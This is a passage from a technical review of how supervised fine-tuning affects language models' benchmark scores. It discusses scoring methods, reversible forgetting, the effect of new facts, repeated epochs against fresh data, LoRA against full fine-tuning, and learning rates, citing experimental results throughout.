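The scoring method can matter far more than this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a model on a sample of MMLU questions under four set-ups, using the same weights each time. The model scored between 75.2% and 77.2% under three set-ups and 21.1% under the fourth, which wrapped the question in a chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the reply) and compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply. Someone who scored the base model with the usual five-shot prompt and the fine-tuned model with the fourth set-up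 could report a drop of more than 50 points even if the model had lost no knowledge.

Models that reason before answering can also reach the length limit before they finish. After SFT, the 30-billion-parameter model in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) hit the limit on 33.7% of its MMLU answers. Preference training reduced this to 7.9%, and the model's MMLU score rose by 15.9 points. If about 62% of the newly finished answers were correct, they would account for the whole gain. Scores in the other four categories changed by between −2.3 and +0.5 points, so a general improvement in the model is unlikely to explain the gain.

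Learning the answer format can also raise a score. *Fragments to Facts* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B's MMLU score rose from 41.3% before fine-tuning to 48.7% after one epoch and 56.5% after ten, mostly because the model followed the answer format more strictly. The very similar Llama-3.1-8B scores around 65% before fine-tuning in another study, so 41.3% probably understated the original model's knowledge.

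### Facts the model recognizes but doesn't produce

*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also shows that a steady MMLU score can hide a large change in how a model answers. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on four-option medical exam questions with explained answers. The model's score on the non-medical MMLU subjects rose slightly, from 64.8% to 65.5%, but its score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions that need a short written answer, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%.

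The researchers then turned TriviaQA questions into multiple-choice questions about the same facts. The model's accuracy on these hardly changed after fine-tuning, so it could still pick out many answers that it no longer wrote correctly. They also examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly after. In 77.3% of them, the answer was too long or in the wrong format for the marking software. When the researchers added four example questions to the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. It may have lost some of the facts needed for the other 30, or it may need a different prompt to answer them.

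The training data were multiple-choice questions, so they gave the model practice at MMLU's format, which a dataset of chat responses wouldn't do. The experiment therefore shows that MMLU scores can fail to reflect a large decline in written answers, but it does little to explain why MMLU scores fall.

The idea that fine-tuning suppresses skills without erasing them is older. Chen and colleagues report that Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argued that a fine-tuned model becomes more likely to treat a prompt as one of its fine-tuning tasks. For example, a model trained on thousands of requests for friendly paragraphs might answer a bare exam question with another friendly paragraph. A prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data can bring the old skill back.

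### Recovering old answers with further training

Retraining a model can reveal knowledge that changing the prompt doesn't. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates.

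To test whether the model had lost the old facts, they trained copies of it for one epoch on half the old questions and tested them on the other half. A model can't infer an invented birthday from other people's birthdays, so this training could help only if the facts were still in the weights. Accuracy on the unseen half returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 updates, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. Nearly all the apparent forgetting was therefore reversible, though reversing it took a lot of data.

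*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this. When the new facts have answers of a similar kind, training can shift the model's representations of both old and new facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The representations of the old facts remain distinct from one another, but the model outputs the wrong answers.

They tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After training it on new facts, they split the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$, into components ordered by size, and subtracted only the largest:

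$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top \qquad\quad W_{\text{edited}} = W_{\text{after}} - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the size of component $i$, and the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its direction. This edit brought back most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. One component per matrix seems far too little to store so many facts, so most of them had probably survived in the rest of the weights. A slower decline remained after the edit, which Palit and colleagues attribute to changes specific to individual facts, so the same training run can stop a model recalling many facts it still stores and gradually erase some.

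Fine-tuning may take much longer to erase knowledge than to change behaviour. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output but could still interpret them in a prompt. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more updates. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern, but neither experiment shows how long erasure would take in a large model.

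*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also found that Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version store facts in nearly the same places. This fits the idea that most knowledge survives, although some facts could still have been lost or altered.

### Training on another model's chat answers

Experiments published in May 2026 resembled ordinary instruction fine-tuning more closely. The researchers used LoRA to train several models on other models' answers to prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then tested each model on 200 questions each from MMLU, IFEval and two mathematics benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some models did much worse at mathematics.

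Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the cause wasn't simply imitation of a weaker model. Removing mathematics problems from the training data made no difference. But a little training on the model's own answers to general chat prompts, written before fine-tuning, usually restored most of the lost performance. Those answers weren't about the test problems, so they could hardly have retaught the mathematics.

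The researchers concluded that the models had picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and used it badly. They then trained models on both kinds of answers, using a label in the prompt to mark whether the answer was in the model's own style or the other model's. Performance generally fell only under the second label, so the trained models could still solve the problems when prompted to use their original style. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception when the researchers trained all its weights. It got worse under both labels, and further training on its own answers didn't fully restore its performance.

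MMLU scores may have held steady because each question needs only a letter, with no long chain of reasoning to disrupt. But with only 200 questions, a real drop of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. If 10% of a model's answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in its score would be about 2.2 points, even with the same questions before and after.

### When the training data contain new facts

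The best evidence for lost knowledge comes from models that learn new facts in fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) began by testing which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, already knew. They asked each question using ten prompts, each with four examples. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as "highly known" if the most probable answer was right for every prompt, "maybe known" if it was right for only some prompts, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were right, and "unknown" if no answer was right.

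They then trained copies of the model on equal-sized datasets from each category and tested them on other facts. They tested each copy twice, once when its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and again after 50 epochs. These are the results, in percent:

| Facts used in training | All test facts, at peak | All test facts, 50 epochs | Highly known test facts, at peak | Highly known test facts, 50 epochs |
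|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Fifty epochs on highly known facts did almost no harm, but fifty epochs on unknown facts cost the model about 40 points on facts it had known well. Repetition alone therefore can't explain the decline. Gekhman and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of example with a linear model:

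$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the dataset, and the other two terms count the known and unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer correctly. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. With such a dataset, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

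The researchers call this overfitting because accuracy on similar held-out questions fell, though they did not track validation loss. They also changed the answer to every unknown training question to "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered then stayed at 61.8%, but the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. Correct answers therefore fell from about 36.3% to 34.4% of all questions, a smaller decline than without the change.

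In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated why training a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on known and new facts together, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they left out the new facts, it ended at 95.8%. The model might have run out of storage space, it might have learned to answer whether or not it knew the answer, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones.

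To separate these possibilities, they trained models on made-up facts about invented names, some realistic and some random strings of characters. The realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, and learning about a fictional city could produce errors about real ones such as Milan. The random strings caused almost none, even with a million new facts. Limited storage or a habit of guessing should have caused harm with both kinds of name, so interference between similar facts is the better explanation.

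Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which contain facts only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs. The 2.6-point drop is about the size of a typical MMLU drop in a stronger model, but it doesn't show that the facts were gone from the weights. After training their model on new facts, Palit and colleagues recovered most of the old ones by editing the weights.

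### Why 240 examples beat 1,920

Accuracy can fall even when a model is trained on each example only once. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama-2 and Llama-3 base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for one epoch. The models were trained to answer factual questions about places without access to reference texts.

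The researchers sorted every fact into one of five levels by how often the base model completed it correctly. They tested each fact by giving the model the beginnings of 21 differently worded statements of it, ten times each. The lowest level contained facts the model never completed correctly, and the highest contained facts it completed correctly more than 75% of the time. They then trained separate models on different amounts of data from each level and compared the models' average accuracy on test facts, giving each of the five levels equal weight.

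The Llama-3 models did best with 240 examples, or 30 updates in batches of eight. Llama-3-8B scored about 54.3% with 240 examples of facts it had never got right and about 45.5% with 1,920, a drop of 8.86 points. The paper's headline figure of a 14% loss compares 240 partly known facts with 1,920 unknown ones, so it reflects both the amount and the kind of data. For facts that the base model had got right 25% to 50% of the time, the loss was about 1.6 points. The best number of examples was different for the Llama-2 models, so 240 isn't a general recommendation.

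At 1,920 examples, how well the model had known the training facts made a large difference. These are Llama-3-8B's scores, in percent:

| How often the base model got the training facts right | Test facts it got right up to 25% of the time | Test facts it got right over 75% of the time | Average over all five levels | Average on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16.1 | 83.5 | 45.5 | 46.2 |
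| Up to 25% | 40.1 | 84.2 | 52.7 | 50.8 |
| 25% to 50% | 36.6 | 90.7 | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| 50% to 75% | 27.2 | 91.7 | 55.2 | 51.0 |
| Over 75% | 24.3 | 93.2 | 53.9 | 50.3 |

Training on partly known facts gave the best overall result, as it did for Gekhman and colleagues. The worst-performing model could answer only about 17% of its training questions, so the harm appeared well before the model had learned most of the new facts.

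Ye and colleagues then undid part of the training. They ranked the weights by relative change, $|w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}| / |w_{\text{before}}|$, and reset the most changed ones to their original values. This is what it did to Llama-3-8B after training on 1,920 examples:

| Share of weights reset | Trained on facts it never got right | Trained on facts it got right 25% to 50% of the time | Trained on facts it got right over 75% of the time |
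|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 58.8 | 55.2 |
| 5% | 49.9 | 61.1 | 57.3 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Resetting 20% of the weights raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points in these three cases. Those weights accounted for over 90% of the total relative change, which is the basis for the paper's claim that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary. But a weight that starts near zero can have a large relative change after moving very little, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the absolute change was unnecessary. Resetting 60% of the weights ruined the model, perhaps because it lost the ability to respond to the training prompt.

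The reset shows that much of the harm could be undone without losing what the model had usefully learned. It is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model still held the facts, because restoring the original weights may have put them back, which a new prompt or unrelated training examples can't do. The reset also closed only about half of the original 13.8-point gap. The best score after training on unknown facts was 55.4%, compared with 62.2% after training on partly known ones.

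### Does full fine-tuning damage knowledge more than LoRA?

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) challenges the idea that instruction fine-tuning changes only the style of answers. It argues that this is roughly true of LoRA, but that full fine-tuning damages knowledge. When GPT-4 rated the models' written answers, models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factual accuracy than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326,000.

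LoRA mainly changed the words that began each sentence, while full fine-tuning changed words throughout. Human experts traced 87% of the false or unhelpful phrases in fully fine-tuned models' answers to training examples about similar ideas, but only 13.9% of those in LoRA models' answers. For instance, one fully fine-tuned model's answer about the longest and shortest English words included material from a training example about the longest basketball tournament. Such an error is more than a formatting problem, but the model may still hold the correct fact.

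The style of the training answers did contribute. Models trained on long, detailed answers sometimes began correctly and then filled out the response with invented facts. Shortening the training answers reduced these errors.

This evidence has limited bearing on MMLU, because Ghosh and colleagues left out multiple-choice tests, which they considered unreliable. They also used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, which may have favoured LoRA. Ye and colleagues found no advantage for LoRA on short factual questions. With a random mixture of facts, LoRA scored 57.8% and full fine-tuning 58.7%, and on other topics LoRA was 2.4 points behind.

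### How to find the cause in a particular model

The easiest check is to score the model before and after fine-tuning in several ways, using the same questions. A developer could compare the probabilities of the answer letters with and without the chat template, then have both models write their answers and read a sample of the mistakes. Refusals, unfinished answers and answers that don't give a letter are signs of a changed way of answering, as is a drop that appears under only one scoring method. Of the three explanations, this one has the strongest support, though its effect ranges from less than a point to most of the score.

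To test for overfitting, the developer can plot validation loss and MMLU across checkpoints. If MMLU falls while validation loss is still improving, overfitting isn't the cause. If both get worse, the cause is less clear, because longer training may be affecting them separately. A second run with the same number of updates but no repeated examples would help to settle this. If MMLU falls just as far in that run, overfitting is unlikely to be the cause.

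Brief further training of the fine-tuned model can then show how much of the drop is recoverable. The training examples should contain none of the tested facts, and answers the model wrote before fine-tuning are a good choice. The original model should get the same training, because practice at answering might raise its score too. Suppose fine-tuning lowers MMLU from 65% to 60%, and the further training raises the fine-tuned model to 64% and the original to 66%. The gap shrinks from five points to two, so about three points of the drop were recoverable, rather than the four you would estimate from the fine-tuned model alone.

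Any lost knowledge should be among the questions that the original model answers correctly under several prompts and the repaired model gets wrong under all of them. Requiring several prompts removes most of the lucky guesses that a simple count of changed answers includes. Some of the missed answers may still be recoverable in another way, so the number of these questions is closer to an upper limit on lost knowledge than a measurement of it. The case for lost knowledge is strongest if the training data taught the model new facts about similar people, places or things. For ordinary instruction data, the 2.6-point fall in the Alpaca experiment is a rough guide to how much is lost, though some of that may have been recoverable too.

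## Do more epochs and more data make the drop worse?

More training can increase forgetting, but there is little evidence that repeating examples is what lowers MMLU scores. In one experiment, training on repeated examples lowered MMLU scores less than training on fresh ones for the same number of weight updates. Another found that models got worse at following instructions as the number of epochs grew, but it didn't test MMLU. Results for large general instruction datasets are mixed, and no one has run the experiment that would settle the question.

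### Separating epochs from data

A developer can lengthen a training run by making more passes over the same examples or by adding new ones. Both add weight updates. With $N$ examples, $E$ epochs and batches of $B$ examples, the update budget is

$$U = \frac{E \times N}{B}$$

Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 examples in batches of eight, then tries two ways of doubling the run:

| Run | Examples | Epochs | Updates |
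|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,000 | 1 | 625 |
| Repeated examples | 5,000 | 2 | 1,250 |
| Fresh examples | 10,000 | 1 | 1,250 |

If the MMLU score is lower after two epochs than after one, the cause might be repetition or the 625 extra updates. Comparing the two longer runs with each other avoids this problem. If both lose the same amount, repetition did no extra harm.

The same ambiguity affects studies that only add data. For instance, when Ye and colleagues increased the number of examples from 240 to 1,920, they also made eight times as many updates.

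The number of updates is only a rough guide to how much a model will forget. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for two epochs with different batch sizes. Smaller batches meant more updates but didn't appear to cause more forgetting, as long as the learning rate was low enough.

### Repeating a few long reasoning examples

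Kopiczko and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison at equal update budgets. Their examples came from the instruction data for Olmo 3, an open model family, and covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. They kept only examples of at most 10,000 tokens whose responses included a complete chain of reasoning. From these they drew nine training sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained base models for 1 to 256 epochs, with at most 51,200 updates per run.

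They tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are the average accuracies over the three tests, in percent, with 51,200 updates in every run:

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
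| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.8 |

Olmo3-7B reached about 39% with 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, more than twice its score after one epoch on 51,200. Its gains levelled off at around 32 to 64 epochs. Qwen3-4B peaked sooner, possibly because it was trained at a higher learning rate than the two larger models.

Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but all three models improved steadily up to eight epochs. The learning rate doesn't explain the advantage of repetition either, because Kopiczko and colleagues tuned each model's rate on the single-pass run, which should have favoured that run.

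Much of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers. Averaged over the three tests, the single-pass Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. A breakdown of its GPQA answers shows how much this matters:

| Epochs | Examples | Answers finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
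|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, while accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. The single-pass model may have finished mostly the easier questions, in which case the 16-epoch model matched its accuracy on a harder set and had therefore improved at answering. Even so, far more of the overall gain came from learning to stop than from getting a larger share of finished answers right.

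Another experiment suggests that the models were learning how to answer rather than new facts. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B separately on solutions that reached the right answer and solutions that reached a wrong one. After 16 epochs, average accuracy was 31.6% with the right solutions and 34.2% with the wrong ones. The researchers suggest the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which gave the model more useful practice.

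Adding new examples still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. With 16 epochs on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase left accuracy almost unchanged (20.6% and 20.8%). The advantage of repetition therefore applies when the total number of training updates is fixed, and isn't a reason to discard good examples.

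### What happened to MMLU

Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B's MMLU score fell less when they trained it repeatedly on 200 examples than when they trained it once on larger datasets for the same number of updates. Their MMLU prompts included five example questions, and they scored the answer choices by log-likelihood, so unfinished answers couldn't have affected the result.

This is the best evidence against blaming a lower MMLU score on repeated examples, but it doesn't show why fresh examples did more harm. Perhaps 51,200 examples contain many more new facts than 200 do, and so have more chances to interfere with similar facts the model already knows. That explanation would fit the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues with realistic and random names, but nobody has tested it on these models.

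The result is also narrow, since it covers one model, with one random seed and a learning rate chosen for reasoning accuracy rather than for MMLU. The researchers present the MMLU scores in a graph rather than a table, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The repeated runs in the MMLU comparison all used 200 examples, whereas the best reasoning scores came from larger sets. We therefore can't assume that training on 3,200 examples for 16 epochs would preserve MMLU scores equally well.

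### More epochs on customers' tasks

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recommending about two epochs and more fresh data. They used four datasets, called support, leasing, security and docs, built for customers of their company, Baseten. A model drafted each response and revised it until it passed an evaluation designed with the customer. The average response length ranged from about 150 tokens in support to 3,000 in docs.

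They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples from each dataset for one, two, four or eight epochs, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule. They then measured validation loss, a model-graded score on the customer's task, and accuracy on IFEval.

Validation loss reached its minimum within about two epochs for every combination of model, dataset and method. By eight epochs it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B overfitted even more. But the task score held steady or improved up to eight epochs, so overfitting again did not visibly hurt performance on the task the models were learning.

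IFEval accuracy fell with more epochs in about half the combinations. The steepest drop was from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight, for Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on the support data. Drops were similar with LoRA and full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the extraction tasks stayed flat.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the overall loss to fine-tuning for any length of time, since the 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78 before it and had already dropped well below that after two epochs. In the steepest case, however, the model lost about 0.05 in the first two epochs and another 0.39 in the next six, so stopping early would have preserved most of its ability to follow instructions.

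The models also got worse at one another's tasks, not only at artificial instructions like those in IFEval. After the longest runs, training on one customer's data had lowered scores on each of the other three tasks by 0.05 to 0.44, on scales from 0 to 1.

These runs don't show how much of the drop comes from repetition and how much from longer training, because eight epochs on the same dataset involve eight times as many updates as one. A model trained once on 40,000 different support examples might have lost just as much on IFEval. The learning-rate schedule also affects the result, as explained in a later section.

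### Fresh examples against repeated ones

In a follow-up experiment, O'Neill and colleagues compared repeated and fresh data while holding the amount of training constant. They used LoRA to train the two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 and 15,000 examples from three of the datasets, for one, two or four epochs. Replacing two passes over 5,000 examples with one pass over 10,000, or four passes over 5,000 with two over 10,000, lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%.

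Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered validation loss in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 5.9%. The compared runs appear to have had the same number of epochs, not the same number of updates, so those on larger datasets probably also benefited from more updates. Even with more data, four epochs gave a higher validation loss than one or two.

The benefit of adding training examples depended mainly on the dataset. In single-epoch runs on Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, increasing the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered validation loss by about 20% on the leasing dataset and 8% on the security dataset. The reductions were similar at all three model sizes.

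IFEval accuracy again fell with more epochs. Between one and four epochs, it dropped in 10 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.15. Each score came from only 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 for an accuracy of 0.6, so the individual results are noisy, but their direction is fairly consistent.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that training on more examples for fewer passes would have preserved more general instruction following. But at equal training budgets, they compare only validation loss. They don't report whether one pass over 10,000 examples left IFEval accuracy higher than two passes over 5,000, which they would need to show to support this conclusion.

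### Why both studies can be right

The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Kopiczko and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Long reasoning, up to 10,000 tokens per example | Customer tasks, average responses of about 150 to 3,000 tokens |
| Examples per update | 1 | 8 to 64 |
| Longest run | 51,200 updates | At most 7,500 updates |
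| Main measures of success | Accuracy on hard reasoning problems | Validation loss and a graded task score |
| Test of general ability | MMLU, from letter probabilities | IFEval, from written responses |

The two papers' results agree where their measurements overlap. In both, repetition raised validation loss without a matching fall in performance on the trained task, apart from the decline in Qwen3-4B. Their conclusions about fresh data differ mainly because they evaluated it differently. If Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen their runs by validation loss, they too would have had reason to avoid heavy repetition.

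Response length probably matters too. A model needs to learn a lot of structure before it can reason for thousands of tokens and then stop, and one pass over 51,200 examples evidently wasn't enough. A 150-token support reply gives it much less to learn, so further passes add less.

*Zipping the Thought* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It compares 6,000 reasoning examples repeated for 64 epochs with 384,000 examples seen once, so the number of example passes is the same. The models, with about 3 billion parameters, trained on either full reasoning or one of two shortened forms, "composed" and "implicit". Fresh data gave larger relative gains with the shortened forms than with full reasoning. Compared with a single pass over the same 6,000 examples, repetition improved results for the composed form but worsened them for the implicit one. Both forms are shorter than full reasoning,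 so length isn't the only factor.

The number of epochs before overfitting begins also varies. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, in every subject area it tested, the target data could be repeated up to 64 times before the models overfit. In the Baseten experiments, the limit was about two.

A model's scores on the two tests of general ability can also change by different amounts. Joshi and colleagues tested nine kinds of ability after training models on chemistry questions, tool use or bar exam questions. Scores fell mainly on tests that require a written response, including IFEval, coding and mathematics. Scores on MMLU and other tests with fixed options stayed comparatively stable. A model could therefore lose half its IFEval accuracy over eight epochs while its MMLU score barely changed.

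The starting model matters too. Kopiczko and colleagues used base models with no instruction training. The models in the Baseten study scored 0.78 on IFEval before fine-tuning, which is high for a base model, so they had probably already learned to follow instructions and had more of that ability to lose.

### Does stopping earlier prevent forgetting?

Training for fewer epochs can limit forgetting, but it won't help much if most of the forgetting happens near the start. Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting began early in training, and they conclude that fewer epochs wouldn't have prevented it. The learning rate made a much larger difference, as the next section explains.

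They also tried to make up for a low learning rate by training longer. A third epoch slightly improved performance on the new task, but two epochs at a higher rate still did better. Comparing two epochs with three doesn't show what would happen after eight or sixteen.

Luo and colleagues found a steep fall in MMLU after their first task. This fall might also have happened in the first of the task's three epochs, or it might have built up over all three. Testing a checkpoint every few hundred updates would show which.

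More epochs can raise an MMLU score if they teach the model the answer format, as happened with Llama-3-8B in *Fragments to Facts*. A rise like this could hide a loss of knowledge.

### What happens with large instruction datasets

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) conducted the widest survey of training choices, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten datasets, producing more than 1,000 models. For three of the base models, they compared training on 1,000 examples with training on 20,000. The larger sets did not consistently improve accuracy across 12 benchmarks, including MMLU.

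This shows that a small dataset can be enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. The usual run in the study lasted ten epochs with batches of 32. At those settings, 1,000 examples would give about 310 updates and 20,000 would give 6,250, so the larger runs probably had 20 times as many updates as well as 20 times as much data. The finding also combines all the benchmarks, so a fall in MMLU could have offset a rise elsewhere.

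To study the effect of epochs, Harada and colleagues mapped the models in two dimensions, based on the probabilities each model gave to text from the tests. Over ten epochs, models trained on different datasets moved towards the same region, which the researchers interpret as a common way of following instructions. Models trained on 20,000 examples tended to lie further from the centre than those trained on 1,000. But two models can be close together on such a map and still have different MMLU scores, so the map is weak evidence of how much they forgot.

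The content of the data mattered even at a fixed size. With 1,000 examples each, the general instruction datasets Alpaca and UltraChat usually improved results, while parts of the FLAN collection made most results worse. Datasets that the base model already predicted well tended to help more. This resembles the earlier finding that training on partly known facts works better than training on unknown ones.

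These experiments may understate how far MMLU scores would fall for a typical developer. Harada and colleagues chose their learning rate and batch size after preliminary runs that they evaluated on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Someone who tunes only for the new task might choose settings that lower MMLU scores more.

Training on larger datasets has lowered scores in some cases and raised them in others. Zheng and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models for one epoch on two large datasets, then averaged their scores on MMLU and four other general tests. The average fell from 66.9 to 64.2 after training on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, but rose from 68.9 to 71.5 after training on about 110,000 coding examples. They used the same low learning rate for both datasets. A higher rate made the drop from the mathematics data much larger.

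A large instruction dataset doesn't have to lower MMLU scores, since Wang and colleagues raised LLaMA-13B's score by fine-tuning it on 100,000 examples from Flan V2. But the Flan collection includes exam-like tasks, which may have given the model practice that a chat dataset of the same size might not provide.

Controlled experiments also use far less data than some developers do. Kopiczko and colleagues note that the Olmo 3 developers fine-tuned on more than 2 million examples for two epochs. That is over 4 million example passes, about 80 times the 51,200 in the longest run of the repetition study. These small experiments are not enough to predict how MMLU scores change between those two amounts.

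A direct test would be to train the same base model on different amounts of one general instruction dataset and track MMLU. With batches of 32, for example, eight epochs on 12,500 examples, two on 50,000 and one on 100,000 all take 3,125 updates, so differences between their scores would show the effect of repetition. Comparing the one-epoch run on 100,000 examples with an eight-epoch run on the same examples, which takes 25,000 updates, would show the effect of training eight times as long.

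The full MMLU test could detect fairly small differences between such runs. If exactly one of two models were right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be about 0.27 points. Two runs with identical settings can also score differently because the training examples are randomly ordered, so the researchers would need to repeat each run several times. They would also need to score both written answers and letter probabilities.

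## Which other training choices decide how much is lost?

The learning rate can matter more than the length of training. In one study, models trained at a fifth of the learning rate scored an average of 31 points higher on general tests and only about two points lower on the new task. The starting model, the source of the training answers and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning also affect how much a model loses. Losses tend to be larger on tests that need a written answer than on MMLU, but one model lost almost 20 points on MMLU after ordinary fine-tuning.

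### Learning rate

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues argued that many reports of severe forgetting came partly from learning rates that were too high. They chose two tasks that open models do badly. In MedCalc, a model reads a patient note and calculates something such as a stroke-risk score. In ESCI, it decides how well a product matches a shopper's search.

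They trained Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on the new task. They then averaged its scores on IFEval, a mathematics test and a coding test, leaving out any test on which the original model had scored below 50%. These are the results for three models trained on MedCalc, in percent:

| Model | MedCalc, rate $10^{-6}$ | MedCalc, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | General tests, rate $10^{-6}$ | General tests, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
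|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

The length of training can't easily explain this gap, because every run used the same 10,100 examples and was limited to about 12,600 updates. The best checkpoint may have come from a different epoch at each learning rate, but it usually came late. Gemma3-4B's best checkpoint at the lower rate, for example, came around epoch 12, after about 7,600 updates, and still kept most of the model's general ability.

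The 31-point gap isn't an MMLU loss. When Lin and colleagues averaged MMLU with four other multiple-choice tests, the higher rate lowered scores less. They suggest that short answers are easier to preserve than long chains of reasoning or working code.

The best learning rate also depends on the data. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on 395,000 mathematics problems did best at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and learned less mathematics at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. On ESCI, the higher rate was harmful when the training answers included reasoning, but it did about as well as the lower rate when the answers were only labels.

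A learning rate that is far too high can make validation loss behave as if the model were overfitting. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA for one epoch at a constant rate of $3 \times 10^{-3}$, three times the best value. Validation loss fell and then rose, ending 1.7 to 5.0 above its lowest point. The model saw each example only once, so repetition can't have been the cause. Lowering the rate along a cosine curve reduced the final loss by about 2 on average.

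### Why smaller updates do less harm

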